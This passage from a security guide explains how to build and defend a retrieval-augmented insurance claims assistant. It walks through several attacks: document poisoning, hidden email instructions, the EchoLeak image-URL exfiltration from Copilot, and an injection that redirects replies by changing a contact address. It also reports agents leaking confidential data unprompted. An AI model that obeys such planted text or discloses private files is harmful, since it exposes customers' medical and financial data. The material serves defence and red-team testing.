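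An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers have trained it so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The insurer stores the vectors in a search index. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector $q$, and the search program compares this with a passage's vector $d$ by cosine similarity:

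$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a customer asks, "Will you pay for damage from a burst pipe?" To keep the arithmetic short, every vector in this example has only three numbers and a length of 3. The question's vector is (2, 1, 2).

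| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "We cover water escaping from pipes in your home" | (2, 2, 1) | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 |
| "We do not cover flooding from rivers or the sea" | (2, −1, 2) | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |
| "We replace a cracked windscreen once a year" | (1, 2, −2) | 0 ÷ 9 = 0 |

The flood passage scores nearly as high as the right one, though it would lead to the opposite answer. A high similarity score shows that a passage is about the same subject as the question, but the passage may not answer it. Many systems therefore take the 50 or so closest passages and rank them again with a slower model that reads the question and each passage together.

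The software numbers the best few passages, puts them in the prompt, and instructs the model to answer only from them and to cite a passage's number after every statement. An ordinary program can check that each cited number belongs to a passage in the prompt, but not whether that passage supports the statement.

### Why a false answer is a security problem

OWASP lists misinformation as a security risk because people and software act on it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's definition covers output credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. If the claims assistant invents flood cover, a handler may approve the claim, or the assistant itself may update the claim and write to the customer. This can happen without an attacker, but a dishonest claimant who notices that certain wording triggers this error can use that wording on purpose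 and keep the reply as evidence for a dispute. OWASP recommends grounding output in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The test asks for short, exact facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Another model grades the answers. If $i$ answers are wrong, $p$ are partly correct and the model declines $a$ questions, then

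$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

The formula excludes fully correct answers, so it gives the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

The October rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November rates come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
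|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, or about 5% of the whole test. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which together with its 50% rate implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A claims department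 would probably prefer Carbon's behaviour, since a handler can deal with a question that the assistant declines.

The test supplies no documents or search tools, so these rates don't show how often a grounded assistant would misstate a policy. They are most relevant when the search finds nothing useful, because the model then has only its memory to draw on, as in the test. The insurer can rely less on the model's caution by having the software send the question to a handler whenever no passage scores above a set similarity. This catches only the clear search failures, since a passage can score 0.78 and still be about a different kind of water damage from the one in the question.

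### Checking an answer against its passages

A groundedness check splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the retrieved passages. If the assistant drafts the reply "Your policy covers burst pipes up to $10,000, and we will pay within five days," the check compares the coverage claim and the payment claim with the passages separately.

| Claim | What the passages contain | What the software does |
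|---|---|---|
| The policy covers burst pipes | The same statement | Keeps it |
| The limit is $10,000 | A limit of $5,000 | Rewrites it with the correct limit |
| The insurer will pay within five days | Nothing about payment times | Removes it, or tells the customer that a handler will answer |

The checker can be a small classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, or a language model that receives only the claim and the passages. An ordinary program can compare amounts and dates. Splitting the answer into claims keeps the checker from missing one false figure in a long, otherwise accurate letter. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the software must turn "it covers this" into "the home policy covers burst pipes" before checking it. The software should also recheck the answer after any rewrite, which can introduce new mistakes.

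The check will also flag correct replies. By the earlier estimate, the assistant misstates a customer's cover 50 times a day. If a checker catches 90% of these errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct replies, it raises 45 true alarms and 999 false ones a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take handlers about 35 hours a day, yet by the earlier estimate the 45 errors would have cost the insurer only about $900. A better approach is for the software to rewrite flagged claims automatically, staying close to the wording of the passage, and to send a handler only the replies that fail a second time.

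Tests of grounded answers give the model documents to read. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one called GDP.pdf, designed by the company Surge AI, with 100 professional tasks drawn from 4,592 pages. The model receives the full text of every page of the documents for its task, so the test measures reading without measuring search. The graders use 1,275 criteria, about 13 for each task, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about half of its attempts:

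$$0.95^{12.75} \approx 0.52$$

That strictness suits a claims letter, because one wrong amount can mislead the customer even if everything else is right. The insurer could grade its own assistant the same way, using old claims for which it already has correct letters.

The data site Voronoi reports that in 2025 tests outside the laboratory, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. Those tests predate the current models. The overall figure doesn't show whether the assistants found poor articles or misread good ones, and these faults need different fixes.

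### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A grounded answer can be wrong because the search returned the wrong passage, the model misread the right one, or the source itself is false. A groundedness check reliably helps only when the model misread the passage.

| Failure | Example | Effect of a groundedness check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | The search returns last year's policy, which had a higher limit | The answer passes, because it matches the passage | Search only the version that applies to the customer's claim |
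| Misread passage | The model overlooks the exception for empty homes | The checker can catch the error if the exception is in the passage | Rewrite the claim or send the question to a handler |
| False source | Someone has put a document with an invented limit in the index | The answer passes, because it matches the document | Control who can add documents |

Staff can find the cause of a wrong answer by putting the correct passage into the prompt by hand. If the answer is then right, the search caused the error, and if it is still wrong, the model misread the passage. If the original answer agreed with a passage from the right document, somebody needs to check that document. The insurer already needs several hundred questions with known answers to test for unsupported replies, and it can use the same set here.

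### How a shared index exposes claim files

Similarity search ignores whose file a passage comes from. If the insurer puts every claim file in one index and a customer asks about compensation for a back injury, the closest passages will probably include other people's medical reports. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) measures a similar problem in the stored memories of AI assistants. When the search ignored permissions, 82% of 100,000 assembled prompts contained at least one item the user had no right to see.

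The insurer could try to stop the leak by filtering the answer before the customer sees it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Protection Is Not One Event*, as part of a survey of 118 papers on defences for RAG. Without any control, their models often copied runs of 20 tokens from documents they were not permitted to quote. A filter that removed matching wording cut this to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from an 8-billion-parameter model. This is possible because a model can reveal a fact without repeating the sentence that contained it. Once someone else's medical report is in the prompt, the insurer should assume that the customer can learn what it contains.

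### Filtering before or after the search

The software can search all the passages, then remove any the user isn't allowed to see before sending the rest to the model. Or it can apply the user's permissions first and search only the permitted passages.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering passages after retrieval "insufficient alone". By then the store has already returned the forbidden passage, and a single faulty filter would let the model read it. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, and another in which permission rules inside the database engine cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

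Neither result is conclusive. If both rates in the second experiment came from 1,000 queries, the improvement is two fewer leaks. In the memory experiment, a filter that ran after the search kept every forbidden item out of the prompts. The 86.1% may therefore count passages that the store returned before filtering, not passages that reached the model.

Filtering after the search can also leave the model with nothing to answer from. If the search returns the 20 closest passages from an index of a million, all 20 may come from files the user isn't allowed to see, and the filter will remove them all. This didn't happen in the memory experiment, because its searches involved only eight distracting items. In that experiment, filtering before the search made the share of relevant, permitted items among the top five results about 30 percentage points higher than with no filter, presumably because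 forbidden items no longer took up places.

A filter that hides every forbidden result can still leak information if it runs too late. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attacks on databases that run the whole query and then hide the forbidden results. The attacker learns about the hidden data from how long the query takes or from details of the response. Some of the attacks target row-level security, the kind of rule that had zero leaks in the test Liu and colleagues cite. The insurer therefore needs to know when its database applies the rule, which isn't clear from the feature's name. Timing attacks are probably harder through a chat assistant, because the model's own delay is longer and varies more.

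Filtering first also has drawbacks. The usual method puts access labels on every passage, so when a claim moves to another handler, the software has to update the labels on all of that claim's passages. The insurer could instead build a separate index for each group of users, but *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that this means storing a copy of each shared passage for every group that can see it. It also finds that searching a single index and filtering the results afterwards is more efficient when a user may see most of the data.

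The insurer's users differ so much that mixing these designs makes sense. Everybody may read the policy library, so it needs no filter. A customer may read only a tiny part of the claim files, so the software should filter them by claim number before searching. Fraud investigations can go in a separate index that the assistant can't reach. A second permission check after the search adds little work and catches mistakes in the first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the methods in much the same way.

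### Who decides what the search may return

The customer's identity should come from the login, never from the message or the model. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a gate between the assistant and the document store applies a policy based on the user's role and relationship to the document. The gate never reads the text of the request, so a customer can't get a stranger's file by claiming to be that person's lawyer. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) also recommends putting the checks outside the language model and running them before the query.

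Email has no login, but the controller's limits on replies help here too. If the search is also limited to the policy library and the one claim the email concerns, a forged email only results in a reply to the real customer.

Some developers use AI to decide who may see what. Liu and colleagues report that one such filter, ARBITER, was right 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93–0.94. *ARBITER* (2025) describes the filter as not yet accurate enough to deploy. But fixed rules depend on correct labels. According to Liu and colleagues, some systems remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were wrong. Claim numbers are easier to label correctly than vaguer categories such as "confidential", which somebody has to judge.

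The index needs as much protection as the files. An attacker who steals a vector can reconstruct much of the original text, even though the vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, the reconstructions scored 83 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording. A form of encryption that still allows similarity search reduced the score to 12. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that such protections commonly make the system slower, less useful or worse at finding passages.

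Some indexes also mark the vectors of deleted passages as deleted without removing them. Liu and colleagues report that attackers could reconstruct text from these vectors until the operator rebuilt the index. If a customer asks the insurer to erase her data, the insurer should therefore rebuild the index as well as delete the file.

### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

Read permissions don't stop an attacker who can write to the index from planting a document that makes the assistant give a false answer. The document can also contain instructions, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that permission checks won't stop these instructions if the user is allowed to read the document.

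Planted text can change an answer only if the search returns it and the model relies on it over the genuine passages. *TRIS* (2026) reports that an early attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted texts for each target question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains why five texts work so well. For most test questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were genuinely relevant, so five planted texts could outnumber them.

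Later attacks need fewer planted documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* uses one text for each question, and *One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports successful attacks on six models with a single document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses only one document. By comparison, Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor through training data. A document planted in a search library competes only with the few passages on its subject, so a larger library gives little protection. However, each document affects only the questions it was written to match.

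*One Shot Dominance* mainly tests public collections such as Wikipedia and calls for further study of private ones with strict access controls. Outsiders can't add to the insurer's policy library, but they can add to its claim files. A repair estimate could contain a sentence saying that the insurer has confirmed flood cover. If the search returned that sentence, the assistant might repeat it, and a groundedness check would find the answer fully supported.

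### Restricting sources and comparing them

The insurer can prevent this by restricting which sources may support which kind of statement. Statements about cover would have to come from the policy library, and the claim file would supply only the facts of the claim. The software can search the two collections separately and label the passages, but the model may still mix them up. The groundedness check should therefore compare each statement about cover with the policy passages alone, so that the sentence in the repair estimate cannot count as support.

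This rule works only if nobody can change the policy library without approval, so the insurer should sign and hash the library's documents as it does its training data. The rule also doesn't detect inflated prices from a garage. That is ordinary insurance fraud, which the fraud team has to investigate with or without an AI system.

Other defences try to detect poisoned documents, either by checking for odd wording or suspicious similarity before a document enters the index or by examining the passages that a search returns. Liu and colleagues cite a guardrail that caught every attack in its test while wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless cases, but the attackers hadn't adapted to it. In another study, attackers with inside knowledge of the system made document detectors miss up to about 96% of poisoned documents. The two results come from different detectors, so the gap between them doesn't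 show how much adapting helps attackers against any one detector, but it is consistent with the earlier results on guardrails.

A system can also cross-check its sources by answering the question from each passage separately and taking the majority answer. If four genuine passages lead to the same answer, a single planted one can't change the result. Some versions come with a mathematical guarantee that the answer won't change unless the attacker controls more than a certain number of passages.

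Voting suits news or encyclopedia articles, where many independent writers report the same fact. An insurance policy usually states each rule once, so one planted passage would tie the vote and two would win it. The insurer is better off trusting the document with authority over the question. When it does compare sources, such as accounts of an accident, it should count all documents from one sender as one vote. Attackers can fake agreement in other ways too. Liu and colleagues report that an attack called consistency collusion got past 70.3% of audits by groups of AI agents.

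Published success rates for all these defences are probably too high. Of the 118 papers in the survey, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but only 11 allowed an attacker to ask several questions and adapt to the replies. Almost all the researchers tested their own defences against attacks they had set up themselves.

Since some poisoned documents will get through, the insurer should log which passages supported each reply. When staff discover a false document, they can delete it from the index without retraining the model. They can then use the log to find the customers who received answers based on the document and send them a correction.

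## Limiting what a deceived model can reach

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 guidance is to limit what the model may do and what its output may reach, because some planted instructions will get past every filter. OWASP attributes excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In the claims assistant, these could be a mail tool that can also delete messages, a service account that can change every open claim, and payments that go out without anyone's approval.

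### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent with all three can try to make it send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than in Willison's version, so the rule also covers attacks in which no data leaves the company, such as changing a payout account. An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval.

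The claims assistant has all three. The insurer could remove a different one for each kind of work:

| What the insurer removes | What the assistant can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Work from text that staff wrote | It can't read customers' emails or garages' estimates |
| Private data | Answer general questions from the policy library | It can't discuss anyone's claim |
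| Changes and outgoing messages | Draft replies and updates for a handler | Handlers have to check and send every draft |

Meta also accepts partial limits. Its example email assistant satisfies the rule if it can write only to trusted recipients. The controller does much the same by restricting replies to the address on the claim, provided that a handler also confirms any change of payout account. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. An agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or repeat a planted falsehood.

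### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Data can leak through features that are easy to overlook, such as image display. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but it could display images in its answers. An outsider could email an employee a message with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that message while answering a question, the instructions could make it put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

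Several safeguards failed. An injection classifier missed the email, and a filter for outside links did not recognize one way of writing them. Another rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites on request. The more basic failure was that Copilot combined a stranger's email with internal files in one prompt, which Reddy and Gujral classify as a breach of least privilege.

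Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in some situations. EchoLeak showed that this kind of theft was possible in a widely used product, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

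### Narrow tools, limited rights and allowed destinations

*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the advice of Steve Wilson, who co-leads the OWASP list. Wilson recommends read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. He works for a security company, but the insurer's own programmers could build most of these controls.

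Developers could replace a general database connection with three tools, one to read a single claim, one to propose a change to it and one to reply to its owner. The reply tool wouldn't accept an address. The controller would look up the owner's address instead, so a deceived model couldn't use the tool to misdirect an email.

The controller can give the assistant a temporary credential that covers only the signed-in customer's claims, instead of using the shared service account. Even a fully deceived model then can't show the customer anything she couldn't already see, and the log records whose request led to each action. When the assistant handles an email, the credential should cover only the claim that the email is about.

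This works less well for staff. A handler may be allowed to open thousands of files, and an assistant with the handler's rights could open them too. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot could read only what the employee could. Madhu Shashanka of the security company Concentric AI argues in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026) that an agent can't leak a file it can't read. The insurer could limit a handler's assistant to the claim open on the handler's screen.

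A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. It matters most for agents that run code. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tools in a separate container. The feature is off by default, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that it "is not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox also doesn't check whether a permitted action is appropriate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

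A list of allowed destinations limits where a deceived model can send data, but EchoLeak shows that every service on the list needs checking for ways to pass data on. Meta suggests that a travel assistant open only web addresses returned by a trusted source, never ones it built itself.

### When approval becomes a habit

Human approval suits irreversible actions, such as making a payment or sending an email. Meta warns that people may confirm approval requests blindly. Blind approval is most likely when requests are frequent, almost always harmless and hard to judge from what the screen shows.

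Suppose 5% of the assistant's 50,000 daily messages lead to a proposed change, and a handler has to approve each change. That makes 2,500 approvals a day, or about 21 hours of work at 30 seconds each. If one request a week is malicious, handlers see about 17,500 requests for every one they should refuse, and few people would stay alert. If only payout account changes need approval, handlers may get 20 requests a day and have time to phone each customer.

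The handler also has to see what will happen, so the controller should display the old and new account numbers and the document the new one came from. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because the attacker may have influenced it. The phone call is a stronger check than a click because it brings in information from outside the conversation. To find out whether handlers approve requests out of habit, the insurer can mix in a few invented requests that they ought to refuse and count how many they approve.

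### Separating the planner from the reader

Even with these controls, a single model still reads untrusted text and chooses what to do next. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing this work between two models. A privileged model plans which tools to use and receives only trusted instructions. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return answers. The privileged model can use those answers in later steps without reading them.

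This protects the choice of actions but not the data that passes through them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the system then sends as planned. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning, 2025) addresses this by labelling data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

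Suppose a thief emails the claims assistant about another person's claim, and hidden text in the email asks for the whole file. CaMeL could handle the email as follows:

1. The planner receives the insurer's standing instruction to answer questions about claims, but not the email itself. It writes a short program that reads the email, extracts the question and claim number, fetches the claim file, drafts an answer and replies to the sender.
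2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs this plan. It reads the email and labels the text with its source and the people who may read it: the thief and the claims staff.
3. The quarantined model extracts the question and the claim number. The hidden text may deceive it, but it can't add a step to the plan.
4. The interpreter fetches the claim file, which only the policyholder and the claims staff may read.
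5. The quarantined model drafts an answer from the question and the file. Only people who may read both of these may read the draft.
6. The plan asks the mail tool to send the draft to the thief. A policy function first checks whether the recipient may read the draft. The thief may not, so the interpreter refuses.

The decisive calculation is the overlap between the two groups of readers:

$$\{\text{thief, staff}\} \cap \{\text{policyholder, staff}\} = \{\text{staff}\}$$

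If the policyholder had sent the email, both groups would have included her and the reply would have gone out. The policy doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the hidden text wouldn't help the thief.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees the contents of a refused tool request may learn private data, but seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. The insurer should therefore keep the request's contents out of any error message that an outsider could receive.

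### What CaMeL blocks and which tasks it loses

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. The attack figures combine both models and cover only the runs that finished.

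| CaMeL's setting | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without policy checks | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| With policy checks | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

Separating the models stopped more than 99% of these attacks before any policy applied, partly because two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. The policy checks stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. At the insurer, the labels would matter more, because nearly every plan ends by sending a reply, which is the action a data thief needs. The size of that reduction in completed tasks also depends on how strict the policies are, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

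Some of the lost tasks conflict with the policy. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the amount and the payee come from the bill, which is untrusted, so a strict policy refuses the payment. Other tasks fail even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. For example, a claim file might show that the garage has sent a revised estimate. An ordinary agent would then read the estimate, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner anticipated it.

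The insurer could avoid some of these failures by having the quarantined model sort each email into one of a dozen request types, each with a plan that staff have checked. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a similar restriction for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the quarantined model may return only true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong option, but couldn't add a new option.

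*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that another model repeatedly rewrote based on what had succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Progent, which restricts tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. It kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task, so it may be a reasonable compromise where a failure would do limited harm.

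An attack's chance of success also depends on the user's request. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content decide what the agent did, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. They succeeded 43–64% of the time when the request was more specific. The claims assistant would be in the most vulnerable group if it were told to do whatever each email asks.

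### Systems that build on CaMeL

The insurer might later let its assistant hand work to other agents, such as one for payments. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when CaMeL runs on each agent separately, the receiving agent treats any text from an untrusted email in the request as a trusted instruction. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and stops any tool's output from entering the instructions.

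The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models without setting any security policies. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, most of the successful attacks were against older models; 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

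CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point.

CaMeL checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before a refusal. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks every possible path through the plan before any tool runs. The insurer could use it to enforce a rule such as

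$$\text{Always}(\text{payout account changed} \Rightarrow \text{customer confirmed by phone})$$

If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The method sometimes rejects a safe plan because it also checks paths that could never occur.

Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a plan changes a value only when a secret condition is true. CaMeL labels the value as secret if the change happens but not if the plan skips it, although the unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Their system closes this gap and comes with computer-checked proofs that labels follow the data. With its checks on, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL.

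It also resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It does better partly because its planner can declare in advance that it will trust certain data, such as the details on a bill. Both successful attacks exploited this by replacing the contents of a file the user had told the agent to pay from. Labels show where payment details came from, but not whether the bill is legitimate. A garage's false invoice would pose the same problem for the insurer, so a person should still approve unusual payments.

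A partial copy of CaMeL may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that checked only an agent's shell commands, and found no clear drop in attack success. The researchers say this result applies to their version, not to every form of CaMeL.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also disclose private information when nobody has tried to deceive it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to a supplier. Each task normally involved four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see. The study counted a violation whenever the agent's final message disclosed any of the information the recipient shouldn't see.

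| Model | Tasks with a violation | Necessary information included |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes an agent negotiating a software renewal that told the supplier about its own company's negotiating tactics, contingency budget and planned acquisition.

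These rates don't predict how often an ordinary email would leak something, because the researchers put sensitive material into every task. Another model judged the disclosures, and its judgments matched people's 83–91% of the time. All nine models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may leak less. But the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones, so greater ability alone may not solve the problem.

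Ordinary requests made the leaks worse. GPT-5's violation rate rose when users asked it to be thorough, and nearly doubled when they listed sources for it to use. Telling the model to withhold sensitive information reduced the violation rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, and the share of necessary information it included fell from 93% to 81%.

A handler at the insurer might ask the assistant to explain thoroughly to a customer why her claim is late, and the assistant might tell her that the fraud team suspects her. An injection classifier would not catch this because there is no injection, and the email would go to the correct address. If the fraud note were labeled as readable only by staff, the interpreter could block the email. But a reply drafted from the whole file would inherit that restriction, so the interpreter would block even a harmless answer. The insurer should therefore label each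 note and letter separately, and give the assistant only the ones the customer may see when it writes to her.

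## Red teaming and penetration testing

Any control on the claims assistant could contain a programming mistake, and two controls that each work alone could fail in combination. The insurer can find such faults by having testers attack the system before a thief does. A penetration test is an authorised attack, with an agreed scope and time limit, that shows how far an intruder could get. Red teaming is broader and can also cover failures that involve no intruder, such as dangerous advice.

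### Testing the model and testing the system

In a model test, testers send prompts to the model and judge the replies. This can show how often a model follows instructions hidden in a document, which helps the insurer choose between models. In a system test, they attack the whole service, including the website, the mailbox, the search index, the controller and the staff who respond to alarms. The two tests can give opposite results. A model that obeys a planted instruction does no harm if the controller refuses the action, and a thief with a handler's password can do harm even if the model ignores every planted instruction. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teams concentrate on the model and overlook the system around it.

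*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. In one, an AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, which let an attacker make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf without having to deceive a model. The team advises testers to start from what a system can do and who uses it, and to try simple methods first, because real attackers seldom bother with mathematically optimised prompts when rewording a request works. It also found that automation lets testers cover more cases, but that people still have to judge content that involves specialist subjects or other cultures, and replies to someone in distress. The paper covers one company's own products and does not compare methods, so it is more useful as advice than as evidence of which method finds the most faults.

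A system test, unlike a model test, can also show whether anyone notices the attack. Red teams from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gained control of central accounts and computers at two critical infrastructure organisations, but only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

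### A penetration test of the claims assistant

The insurer first gives the testers written permission, since their attacks would otherwise be a crime in most countries. The document lists the systems, accounts and dates, the actions that testers may not take, and a person who can stop the test at any hour. The insurer can't authorise an attack on another company's computers, so the provider of its rented model has to agree separately, or the provider's systems stay out of scope. Sinha and colleagues include such rules of engagement among the practices that AI red teams should borrow from conventional red teams. The testers receive two customer accounts, a handler's account and a copy of the service filled with invented claims.

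The testers then choose goals from the insurer's threat model, such as getting a claim file to an outside address. They also look for routes that the threat model missed, because its writers may have made the same mistakes as the people who built the system.

The next step is automated probing with tools such as garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. It sends the target a library of known attack prompts, runs detectors on the replies and reports how often each kind of attack succeeded. The scan gives a quick baseline, and the insurer can repeat it whenever it changes the model. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, helps testers build their own attacks. It can translate or disguise a prompt, or have a second model converse with the target and change its approach after each reply. It can also score whether an attempt reached its goal, but the scoring is imperfect, so people have to check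 the successes it reports.

Human testers then look for ways to combine small failures. Suppose a tester notices that the assistant can update a policyholder's email address. The controller sends replies only to the email address on the claim, and a handler phones the customer before any change of payout account. Both rules work, but no rule protects the email address. A stranger could send an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant replace the address, and the next reply would go to the stranger.

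The testers have to prove that this does harm, because a developer may otherwise dismiss it as odd behaviour by the model. They run the attack on an invented claim, receive its details at their own address and stop there. Opening real files would add nothing to the proof and would itself be a privacy breach. Their report might record the finding like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
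| Result | An outsider can receive another person's claim details |
| Route | Stranger's email, update tool, next reply |
| Evidence | The model requested the change after 6 of 200 test emails, and the controller accepted all 6 |
| Harm | Exposure of medical and bank details, shown on one invented claim |
| Cause | The phone check covers payout accounts but not contact details |
| Repair | The controller holds every change of contact details until a handler confirms it by calling the old phone number |
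| Owner | Claims software lead |
| Retest | The original 200 emails, then a script in place of the model that requests 1,000 varied changes |

The retest should cover more than the original attack. If the developers protected only the email address, the 200 emails would all fail, but the same tool could still change the phone number. A thief who changed the number first would receive the handler's call about the payout account. The testers should also check that an honest customer can still update their details after moving house. Majumdar and colleagues warn that without this cycle of tracking, repairing and checking, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

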